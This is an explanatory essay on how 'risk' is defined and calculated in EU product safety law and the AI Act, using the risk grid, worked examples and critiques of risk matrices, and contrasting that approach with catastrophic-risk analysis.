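# What "Risk" Means in Product Safety Law and in Catastrophic Risk Analysis

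## The meanings of risk and the basics of European product safety law

Product safety law sets the conditions under which businesses may sell goods and lets public authorities take dangerous ones off sale. In the European Union it covers toys, electrical equipment, machinery and most other consumer products. In 2024 the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) extended the same model to artificial intelligence. Risk is central to this legislation, which defines it as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Researchers who study catastrophes, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or an AI system that escapes human control, use the same two quantities but treat each quite differently. With the AI Act, both approaches now apply to artificial intelligence.

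### Senses of the word

In everyday speech a risk is, loosely, a situation in which something bad may happen but need not. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson separates five more technical senses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). An example from Hansson's *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* helps to tell them apart. Suppose that a certain person has a 10% probability of contracting lung cancer from smoking. "Risk" can then mean:

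- the unwanted event, here the cancer;
- the cause of that event, here the smoking;
- the probability of the event, here 10%;
- the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity;
- a feature of the decision, namely that the person deciding knows the probabilities.

Expected loss from accidents is usually measured in deaths. A possible accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people has an expected loss of 0.05 deaths. The use of "risk" to mean expected loss entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some analysts now regard this as the only correct use of the word.

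The sense of "risk" that concerns decisions comes from decision theory, where a choice is "under risk" if the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" if they are unknown or only partly known. Strictly speaking, almost no decisions outside casino games are made under risk. Hansson argues that people who treat a practical problem as a decision under risk have chosen to simplify it. The simplification is harmless for a component whose failure rate engineers know from long service, but much less so for a new type of component whose failure rate is an expert's guess.

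Kaplan and Garrick, two consultants who worked on nuclear safety, proposed a definition that keeps more of the information. As Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, put it, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of them:

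R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

To draw risk as a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. The curve shows the chance of a loss of any given size or worse. Expected loss is the mean of this curve, and Kaplan and Garrick object to using the mean in place of the curve. An installation with a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person has the same expected loss, 0.01 deaths, as one with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 100,000, but hardly anyone would call them equally risky. Kaplan and Garrick therefore prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence" rather than "probability times consequence".

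Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard however anyone crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. In the notation above, a hazard is the same set as a risk, without the probabilities. They also distinguish frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which they define as a degree of belief. They calibrate it with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has of drawing 632 or lower. The same person can have that much confidence in a horse that will run only once. On this view, a lack of data is no excuse for refusing to give a probability, because probabilities are meant for that situation.

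Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had complained that no list of scenarios can be complete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added an "other" category, with its own probability, for every scenario the analysts had not thought of. Hansson, however, writes that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to some dangers, and that engineers protect against these too, for instance by building a bridge to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect.

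### The legal definitions

Two EU regulations define the general terms of product safety law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, applies to consumer products wherever no more specific law does. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the Market Surveillance Regulation, governs how national authorities check products that fall under specific laws. The AI Act has its own definition of risk in Article 3(2).

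| | General Product Safety Regulation | Market Surveillance Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The probability of "a hazard causing harm", combined with the degree of severity of the harm (Article 3(4)) | The same wording (Article 3(18)) | The probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity; no mention of a hazard (Article 3(2)) |
| The line between acceptable and unacceptable | A "safe product" presents no risk, or only the minimum compatible with its use and with a high level of protection (Article 3(2)) | A "product presenting a risk" could harm protected interests to a degree beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" (Article 3(19)) | Borrows "product presenting a risk", limited to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 79) |
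| Serious risk | A risk that calls for rapid intervention by the authorities (Article 3(5)) | A product presenting a risk for which probability and severity together call for rapid intervention (Article 3(20)) | No separate definition |

None of these texts defines risk as probability multiplied by severity. "Combination" leaves open how an assessor puts the two together, and in that respect the law is closer to Kaplan and Garrick than to expected loss. It is further from them in that the two product regulations refer to a hazard and "that harm", in the singular, whereas a set of triplets covers all the scenarios at once. The singular is weak evidence by itself, because drafters use it for many reasons, but the wording includes no instruction for adding up a large number of unlikely scenarios. In practice assessors rely on the risk grid, a table that converts a severity level and a probability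 band into low, medium, high or serious risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) contains the criteria for assessing the level. Under the distinction in Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025), such a result is qualitative because it is an adjective, while a quantitative analysis produces a probability distribution over outcomes.

Every product carries some risk in the sense of Article 3(18), and a kitchen knife carries a good deal. The knife becomes a "product presenting a risk" only when the danger exceeds what is reasonable for its intended purpose (the use its maker has in mind) or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The law therefore compares a product's risk with a level that people already accept for products of that kind. The maker does not have to match the safest competitor, because under Article 6(2)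 of the General Product Safety Regulation, the existence of a less risky alternative is not a ground for considering a product dangerous.

The law sets no numerical threshold for a "serious" risk either. A risk is serious when an assessment shows that the authorities must act fast, even if its effects are not immediate. The Market Surveillance Regulation covers harm to health and safety, the workplace, consumers, the environment, public security and other public interests, but only where the relevant product law protects them. For example, harm to public security does not count under a toy law that protects only children's health.

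A different definition is common in corporate risk management. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's risk management guidelines, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation that applies the guidelines, and the effect can be good or bad. For a toy manufacturer, a fall in the price of plastic is a risk in this sense, and so is an expensive recall. A child choking on a loose part counts only through its effect on the company's objectives. If one of those objectives is that no child gets hurt, this approach may well lead to the same design as EU product law. But the definition does not require this objective, while EU product law treats the child's injury as the harm, regardless of how it affects the company.

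### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of a society or larger, although authors set different thresholds. Existential risk, a narrower term, is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It could lead to a catastrophe, but some losses of control might do little harm.

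People who discuss these subjects switch between Hansson's senses without noticing. "Extinction is an existential risk" refers to an event, "advanced AI is an existential risk" to a cause, and "the existential risk this century is 5%" to a probability. Risk in the legal sense always includes both a probability and a severity, so it differs from all three. In the AI Act, a "high-risk" system is one that falls into certain legal categories, largely because of its intended purpose, so software that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even though nobody expects it to cause societal collapse. The Act reserves a separate term, "systemic risk", for the most capable general-purpose models. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether "the risk is high", because one is thinking about how bad the outcome would be and the other about how unlikely it is.

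### How harmonised product law works

Most EU product laws follow a template from 2008 called the New Legislative Framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the framework as largely a set of standard provisions that legislators apply to each sectoral law. Toys, lifts, medical devices and high-risk AI systems therefore go through much the same stages.

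The law itself contains only essential requirements, which describe a result and leave the method open. For example, toys for children under three must not have parts small enough for a child to swallow or inhale. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Technical detail comes from harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standardisation organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write them, and committees made up largely of industry experts draft them. The standard for toys, for example, describes a test in which a part is too small if it fits inside a small cylinder. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that believes the product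 breaks the law must show why.

Article 7 of the General Product Safety Regulation limits the presumption to the risks and risk categories that the standard covers. An authority may still act on evidence that a product meeting the standard is dangerous. A manufacturer may prove compliance without following the standard, though this is usually more work. If no standard exists, the manufacturer has to interpret the essential requirements alone.

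That happens often enough to be a political problem. A Commission evaluation in June 2025 drew attention to the slow delivery of standards, and Ashton adds that rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made the delays worse by raising the legal status of harmonised standards. One remedy is for the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which serve the same purpose, but industry dislikes the idea. A political deal of 9 June 2026 on two sets of product laws lets the Commission write them without first asking the standardisation organisations, but only as a last resort, and limits this power to 48 months.

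The next step is conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer checks the product against the requirements, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. The manufacturer does all of this in-house for many products, but for others an independent laboratory or certifier, called a notified body, must take part. Of the sensitive uses of AI listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, only biometric systems can at present require a notified body. The rules are lighter for ordinary consumer goods outside the sectoral laws. The manufacturer carries out an internal risk analysis and keeps the documentation for ten years. The safety assessment of such a product takes into account, where relevant, its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".

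The manufacturer may place the product on the market only after that. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Most of the duties are tied to this moment. Keeping a prototype in a workshop does not count as placing it on the market, and neither does reselling an item that has already been placed there. When the Commission evaluated the framework in 2022, it found this focus on first supply awkward for goods that people repair or recycle, since their compliance might need checking more than once. Ashton reports that the Commission scheduled proposals to revise the framework for the third quarter of 2026.

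After that, national market surveillance authorities inspect documents and test samples. They can order a withdrawal, which stops a product from reaching buyers, or a recall, which brings back products that buyers already have. They cannot check every product, so Article 11 of the Market Surveillance Regulation requires them to choose their checks by risk. The factors include possible hazards and, where available, their occurrence on the market, the company's past record, and consumer complaints. In 2024 the authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants, which the Commission calls insufficient. In 2025 they raised 4,671 alerts about dangerous non-food products. By Ashton's figures, 36% of these were for cosmetics, 16% for toys and 11% for electrical goods.

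Surveillance exists because even careful testing before sale misses some hazards. Hansson gives the example of car airbags, which were introduced on a mass scale around 1990. Engineers had first run crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design. The airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor, and the engineers then made them much safer by studying real accidents. Correcting products after they cause harm works well as long as the harm is small enough to learn from.

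### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of those dates. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted it, perhaps because the Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

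| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the definition of risk, and the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans concerning AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; end of the transition for marking synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
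| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

The preamble to the Digital Omnibus attributes the delay to the slow establishment of national authorities and to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, which is a general problem in product law. As of December 2026, the prohibitions and the rules for general-purpose models are in force, but the requirements for high-risk systems, the part of the Act closest to classical product safety law, are not yet binding.

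A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting those requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For AI in machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

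## How authorities calculate a product's risk level

When a national authority finds a dangerous product on sale, it has to determine the level of risk. If the risk is serious, the authority must report its measures through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products, so that other member states can look for the product on their own markets. For lower risks, the report is optional. The method for determining the level is in Annex II of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173, which has applied since 13 December 2024. The European Commission carried most of the method over from its guidelines for RAPEX, the former name of Safety Gate. Those guidelines, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), contain the reasons for many rules that appear in the Annex without explanation.

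### From a hazard to a risk level

An assessor begins with a hazard, such as a sharp edge or a weak hinge, and writes a harm scenario describing how it could injure someone. The scenario has at least three steps: the product has a defect or creates a dangerous situation, this causes an accident, and the accident causes harm. The assessor may divide these into as many as five steps. The first scenario has to involve an intended user using the product in a foreseeable way. The assessor may then write others for children, misuse or further hazards.

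The limit on steps matters because each extra condition tends to lower the probability, so adding unnecessary ones makes the product look safer. The Annex therefore requires the "shortest path to harm". The older guidelines set no maximum, and some of their worked examples have seven steps.

The assessor then gives each step a probability and multiplies. In the Commission's standard example, the head of a badly made hammer breaks at some point in the hammer's life (1/10), a piece hits the user (1/10), it hits the head (1/3), and it hits an eye (1/20):

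1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000

Multiplying these probabilities is exact if each figure is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened, as in the hammer example. The method therefore does not need the assumption of independence that *Product risk assessment* (Hunte, Neil and Fenton, 2020) attributes to it. That assumption becomes a problem when an assessor takes the figures from separate databases and ignores the connection between them.

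Finding the figures is the hardest part of the calculation. Assessors use laboratory tests, injury databases, complaints and experience with similar products, and they estimate any figures these sources don't provide. The Commission recommends a discussion among three to five experts, especially for a product new to the market. It also warns against treating a lack of reported accidents as a sign of low risk.

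Severity has four levels, which depend mainly on how fully the victim can recover. A more abstract version of the scale covers other interests that a product law may protect, such as the environment or property.

| Level | Harm to health | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor: basic treatment is enough, and recovery is usually complete | Usually reversible in the short term without a specialist |
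| 2 | Moderate: perhaps a hospital visit but generally no stay; limited functioning for up to six months | Reversible within a certain period with a specialist's help |
| 3 | Severe: normally a hospital stay, with effects for more than six months or a permanent loss of function | Significant, and irreversible without considerable specialist effort |
| 4 | Life-threatening: actual or possible death, effects on reproduction or offspring, or more than about 10% disability | Large, and irreversible in several respects |

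The assessor uses the severity and the probability to look up the risk level in the risk grid. Each row covers probabilities from its own figure up to the figure in the row above.

| Probability over the product's foreseeable lifetime | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
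| Over 1/100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1/10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1/100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

In most of the grid, each extra level of severity lowers the probability threshold for a serious risk tenfold. A risk is serious above 1/100 at severity 2, above 1/1,000 at severity 3 and above 1/10,000 at severity 4. Multiplying the probability by a severity score that rises tenfold per level would produce the same pattern. The grid therefore combines probability and severity much as a rounded expected-loss calculation would, although the legal definition of risk leaves open how to combine them. Severity 1 is an exception, since a minor injury never counts as a serious risk, however likely it is.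 The Commission attributes the jump between levels 1 and 2 to the method it adapted, which had five levels of severity.

If a product has several harm scenarios, the assessor repeats the procedure for each, and the highest level becomes the level of the product.

### A folding chair

Suppose that an authority tests a folding chair and suspects its hinge. The assessor estimates that the hinge will fail in one chair in 100, that one failure in ten will throw the user to the floor head first, and that one such fall in 50 will be fatal:

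1/100 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/50,000

Death is severity 4, and 1/50,000 lies between 1/10,000 and 1/100,000, so the risk is high.

The assessor would then try other scenarios. A user who puts out a hand may break a wrist, which is a severity 2 injury in the 2019 guidelines. If one hinge failure in five causes a broken wrist, the probability is 1/500, a hundred times as high as for the death, and the risk level is again high.

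Because these figures are guesses, the European Commission recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor changes an estimate and checks whether the risk level changes. If the hinge fails in one chair in ten, the fatal scenario has a probability of 1/5,000 and the risk is serious. If it fails in one chair in 1,000, the probability is 1/500,000 and the risk is medium. The Commission suggests using the higher level when the result changes this easily. Other results change less easily. One of the Commission's examples is a candle containing seeds that can catch fire and poison people with the fumes. Lowering one estimate from 5% to 0.1% cuts the probability of a death from 0.00675 to 0.000135, but the risk stays serious.

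The guidelines also give the example of a folding chair whose mechanism can trap fingers. The risks of a pinched finger (probability 1/500) and a broken finger (1/500,000) are both low. But a person who shifts the chair while sitting on it may lose part of a finger. This scenario has a probability of 1/6,000 and a severity of 3, which makes the whole chair high risk.

### When authorities may presume a serious risk

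In some cases an authority may skip the calculation. Under point 4 of the European Commission's Annex, it presumes a serious risk if:

- the company that sold the product, or the online marketplace that listed it, has said that the risk is serious;
- the company has voluntarily recalled or withdrawn the product, or the marketplace has taken down the listing;
- the product contains a chemical that EU product law bans, or more of a chemical than the law allows;
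- good evidence shows that a certain feature consistently leads to a serious risk, as with small parts in toys for children under three, highly flammable children's nightwear, drawstrings at the neck of young children's clothes, and electrical goods with defective components that can cause shocks or fire;
- the product has "probable harm levels" of 3 or 4, and users cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves or do not have adequate information about how to do so.

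The presumption about probable harm could override much of the grid. The chair above may well be presumed a serious risk, because users cannot see a weak hinge and a fatal fall is severity 4, even though the calculation gives only "high". How many products the presumption covers depends largely on the word "probable", which the Annex does not define. If it means more likely than not, the presumption adds nothing, because the grid already rates every harm of severity 3 or 4 as serious at that probability. If it means merely possible, hardly any product with a dangerous hidden defect would need a calculation. The Commission presumably meant something in between.

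### What the grid cannot distinguish

Severity level 4 begins at a disability of about 10% and has no upper limit, so a scenario in which one person dies has the same severity level as one in which a billion die. Member states may depart from the severity classification in exceptional cases if they justify it, but the grid has no column for a level above 4. The table below compares the chair with three invented scenarios and gives the expected loss of each in deaths.

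| Scenario | Probability | Expected deaths | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair kills one person | 1/50,000 | 0.00002 | High |
| A product kills one person | 1/500,000 | 0.000002 | Medium |
| A product kills a billion people | 1/500,000 | 2,000 | Medium |
| A product kills a billion people | 1/2,000,000 | 500 | Low |

At a probability of 1/500,000, one death and a billion deaths are both a medium risk, although the expected deaths differ by a factor of a billion. The scenario at 1/2,000,000 is two risk levels below the chair, even though it has 25 million times as many expected deaths.

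That last result comes from the bottom row of the grid, where every harm is rated low risk whatever its severity. The Commission wanted something like this. Its 2019 guidelines let assessors consider even "totally unperceived" scenarios with very severe injuries, because their probability will always be very low, which possibly keeps them from influencing the result too much. This is sensible for chairs, since one can always imagine a freak accident that ends in death. But the same rule also gives a low rating to an unlikely scenario with enormous losses. That makes little difference where accidents are of similar size, but it greatly understates the risk where losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total.

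To estimate the effect of the cap, we can continue the tenfold rule past level 4. If each tenfold increase in deaths added a level, a billion deaths would be level 13, and the risk would be serious above a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, rather than the actual threshold of 1 in 10,000. This would be a poor design for a real grid because nobody could estimate a probability that small for a product.

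Another limit is that the probability refers to a single item over its foreseeable lifetime. At 1/50,000 per chair, a production run of 50 chairs has 0.001 expected deaths and a run of five million has 100, but both are rated high risk. The European Commission deliberately left sales figures out of the probability. Authorities include the number of items in their notification, and under the 2019 guidelines they consider it when they choose a measure. The risk level is also the same whether a probability of 1/50,000 is spread over twenty years of use or concentrated in one.

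Other regulators keep the method but relax this limit. The *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024), from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), uses the same grid for a single item, then a second table that adjusts the risk level for the number of items in use. With more than a million items, a low risk becomes high and a medium risk becomes serious. The folding chair's risk would become serious with more than 500,000 in use. The British assessor also records, as a yes or no, whether one incident could injure several people. The answer does not change the risk level, but it informs the later decision on what to do. Health Canada also separates the risk to a user from the risk to the population, and its severity scale has five levels, the highest of which is death. Neither system's severity scale distinguishes one death from many.

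Because only the highest risk level counts, the method also ignores the combined risk from several scenarios. A product that could kill its user in ten separate ways, each with a probability of 1/50,000, is rated a high risk, the same as a product with only one. The combined probability is about 1/5,000, which would be rated serious. The Commission gives several reasons for not adding risks up. The true combined probability is lower than the sum, the probability bands are so wide that it would take many scenarios to reach the next one, and the estimates already tend to err on the safe side. An assessor could also think up hundreds of scenarios, which would make the total grow "endlessly".

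Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The sum does differ from the true figure, but only by about a hundredth of one per cent for the ten scenarios above if they are independent. The argument about endless scenarios works only if the scenarios overlap. When an assessor divides one scenario into parts that exclude each other, the sum stays the same, but the highest-level rule can give a different answer. Suppose the assessor splits the fatal fall from the chair into falls forwards, backwards and sideways, all equally likely. Each has a probability of 1/150,000, so the chair's risk level drops from high to medium even though its hinge has not changed. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve avoids this because it adds the probabilities of the three falls together. In practice, the requirement to describe the shortest path to harm discourages such splitting, and an authority has little reason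 to play down the risk of a product it is investigating. The rule is a bigger problem where a danger consists of a very large number of unlikely scenarios.

### Criticism of risk matrices

Risk analysts call this kind of table a risk matrix, and companies and governments use them to rate risks in areas as different as road building and terrorism. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) analysed their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. Cox also argued that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that the ratings are no basis for dividing a safety budget.

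A risk matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse accidents are also rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain this with Cox's smallest example, a two-by-two matrix. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix rates a hazard low if both are below 0.5, high if both are above 0.5, and medium otherwise. If frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, a hazard with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.40 and a product of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. A hazard with severity 0.70 has frequency 0.05 and a product of 0.035, but the matrix rates it medium. Every medium hazard on this line has a smaller product than every low one, so the matrix always ranks a medium and a low hazard in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the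 time.

The EU grid is less prone to this error because its rows are a factor of ten apart. If each severity level also covered a tenfold range, a risk at severity 2 or above could exceed a risk rated one level higher, but by no more than about a factor of ten. This limit does not apply at severity 4, because that level has no upper end.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's claim on real data, the risk of catching one of twelve infections from a blood transfusion in Canada between 1987 and 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still put the observed risks in the right order, though its "low" category covered a thousandfold range. It ranked smaller risks above larger ones only after the researchers added four artificial data points to fill a gap. It rated two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, and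 a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low. The researchers concluded that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. Twelve infections, with severity scores the researchers assigned themselves, are weak evidence that the problem is limited, but the study does show that a matrix can rank risks correctly despite a negative correlation.

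Later work has not settled the dispute. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a survey of the literature, concludes that the flaws persist. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices did not always convey risks better than plain text. Labels that reflected the unequal steps of the scale helped people read the matrices.

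Hunte and colleagues criticise the EU method in particular. They object that an assessor enters a single number for each step, when a range would better reflect the uncertainty, and that varying those numbers by hand does not help much with a novel product that has little or no history. They propose a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities and updates them all as evidence comes in. In one of their examples, a product fails once in 2,000 uses during testing. The model's mean failure probability in real use is 0.001 if the tests resembled normal use and 0.02 if the testing was poor. That twentyfold difference is enough to change the row on the EU grid. Some of their other complaints are overstated. They write that the method ignores how often people use a product and how it wears out, but under the 2019 guidelines assessors should consider both.

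### A grid for deciding how fast to act

Cox judged matrices as a way to rank risks and decide how to spend money on them, but the EU grid has a narrower purpose. According to the European Commission's *EU general risk assessment methodology* (2015), which contains almost the same grid, the assessment helps an authority decide whether a product needs rapid intervention, whether to send an alert and which measures are proportionate. Normally the authority has already found that the product breaks the rules, and it must act against such products at every level of risk, so the level mainly affects how quickly and forcefully it responds. One member state told the Commission that it sends a letter for a low risk, bans sales or orders a withdrawal for a medium one, and orders a withdrawal or recall for a serious one.

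A rough answer is often enough for this purpose. Earlier methods led authorities in different countries to different results for the same kind of product. With the stepwise procedure, two assessors who disagree can find the exact step where their assessments differ. An authority may still act when the rating is low. The 2019 guidelines mention a fastening on a drinks container that could come loose and choke a child. Even if such a death is extremely unlikely, the authority may ask for a different lid. Manufacturers must not use the grid as a design target. They have to deal with all relevant hazards before they sell a product.

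To deal with poor information, the Commission also suggested in 2015 drawing a small bubble on the grid for a well-understood product and a large one, covering several cells, for a new product whose dangers are unclear. It compared this to the response to the volcanic ash cloud over Europe, when authorities restricted flights heavily at first and relaxed the rules as they learned more. The binding Annex of 2024 includes neither the bubbles nor the sensitivity analysis.

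*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* argues that even in an emergency, a very simple calculation with real numbers, or the informal judgement of experts, is better than a matrix. The EU method partly answers this objection, since assessors calculate a probability before they look at the grid and must attach their reasoning to the notification. However, they have no comparable number for severity. This hardly matters for chairs, hammers and candles, because an accident usually injures the user or a few people nearby, and an authority that gets the level wrong can correct it after the next report. If a single event could kill a very large number of people, the lack of a severity number would affect even the decision about how fast to act, because any probability below one in a million would put the product in the least urgent category.

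## How the AI Act sorts AI systems by risk

The risk grid turns estimates about one product into a risk level. The AI Act also has risk levels, but the legislator assigned uses of AI to them in advance, in lists. A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) classifies a system mainly by comparing its intended purpose with the text of the Act. The provider estimates probabilities later, as part of the risk management that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

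### The tiers

| Tier | What is in it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (Article 5) | Practices such as social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use such systems, apart from listed exceptions |
| High-risk (Article 6) | Certain products and safety components under the laws in Annex I; the sensitive uses in Annex III | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and the other requirements |
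| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic content, among others | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
| The rest | Everything else | Voluntary codes of conduct |

A system can fall under both the second and third rows, so the third is not really a level between the second and the fourth. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also tell them that it is a machine. General-purpose models are outside this scheme because the Act regulates them according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

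A calculation of probability and severity could not produce some of these results. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. The banned and permitted uses may involve identical software with the same chance of misreading a face, and differ only in purpose. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains such exceptions as the result of two balancing steps. The legislator first weighed the possible harm to people's rights against the system's purpose, then weighed the remaining risk against the burden that regulation would put on companies and authorities. Depending on the result, the Act bans the system to avoid the risk, sets requirements to reduce it, or accepts it.

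A few of the prohibitions do refer to likelihood. A system that exploits people's vulnerabilities is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to do so. The 2026 bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material cover systems built to produce such material, as well as systems with inadequate safeguards whose design makes it a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Both tests require a judgement about probability without setting a numerical threshold.

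Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls within the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as a use already listed. However, the Act gives no figures for the risk of the listed uses, and Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in any official document from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

### Two routes to high-risk status

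The first route, in Article 6(1), is for products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if that law requires a third party to assess the product's conformity. In a lift, for example, software that detects a person standing in the doorway is a safety component, but software that chooses the music is not.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes the definition of a safety component, citing the vagueness of the old one as one reason. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or similar purposes do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that assigns lifts to floors to shorten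 queues is therefore normally outside the definition, but it is covered if a fault could move a lift with its doors open. The amendments also exclude products that need a third-party assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The test of intended purpose gives the provider some control over the classification, because the provider determines what a system is for. The test of failure does not depend on the provider's intentions. As worded, it doesn't depend on the probability of a failure either, only on what a failure would do.

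The amendments moved the EU's machinery law from Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act's requirements apply directly, to Section B, where the Act still classifies systems but leaves the requirements to the sectoral law. The AI that stops a robot arm from hitting a worker can therefore still be high-risk, but its manufacturer's corresponding duties will be in the machinery law once the Commission has written them. For the products left in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing law already protects people at least as well, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited.

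The second route, in Article 6(2), is the list in Annex III. It covers particular uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. These uses include assessing creditworthiness and evaluating job candidates.

Article 6(3) contains an exemption for systems on this list that pose no significant risk of harm. It applies if the system only:

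- performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so software that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics does not qualify for the exemption. The exemption's conditions concern how much a system influences a decision, and a provider can apply them without estimating any probability.

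The provider decides alone whether the exemption applies, records the reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider who misclassified it to escape the requirements. The 2026 amendments kept the registration but removed some of the information it must contain, including the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Outsiders who want to challenge a classification therefore now have less information.

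### Managing risk under Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For software that ranks job applicants, one hazard might be that it has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with career gaps. In the harm scenario, a well-qualified mother returning to work gets a low rank, no recruiter reads her application, and she suffers discrimination.

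The provider then estimates and evaluates the risk from the system's intended purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting every applicant below a certain rank without reading their applications. The provider must also evaluate any further risks that data from actual use reveals.

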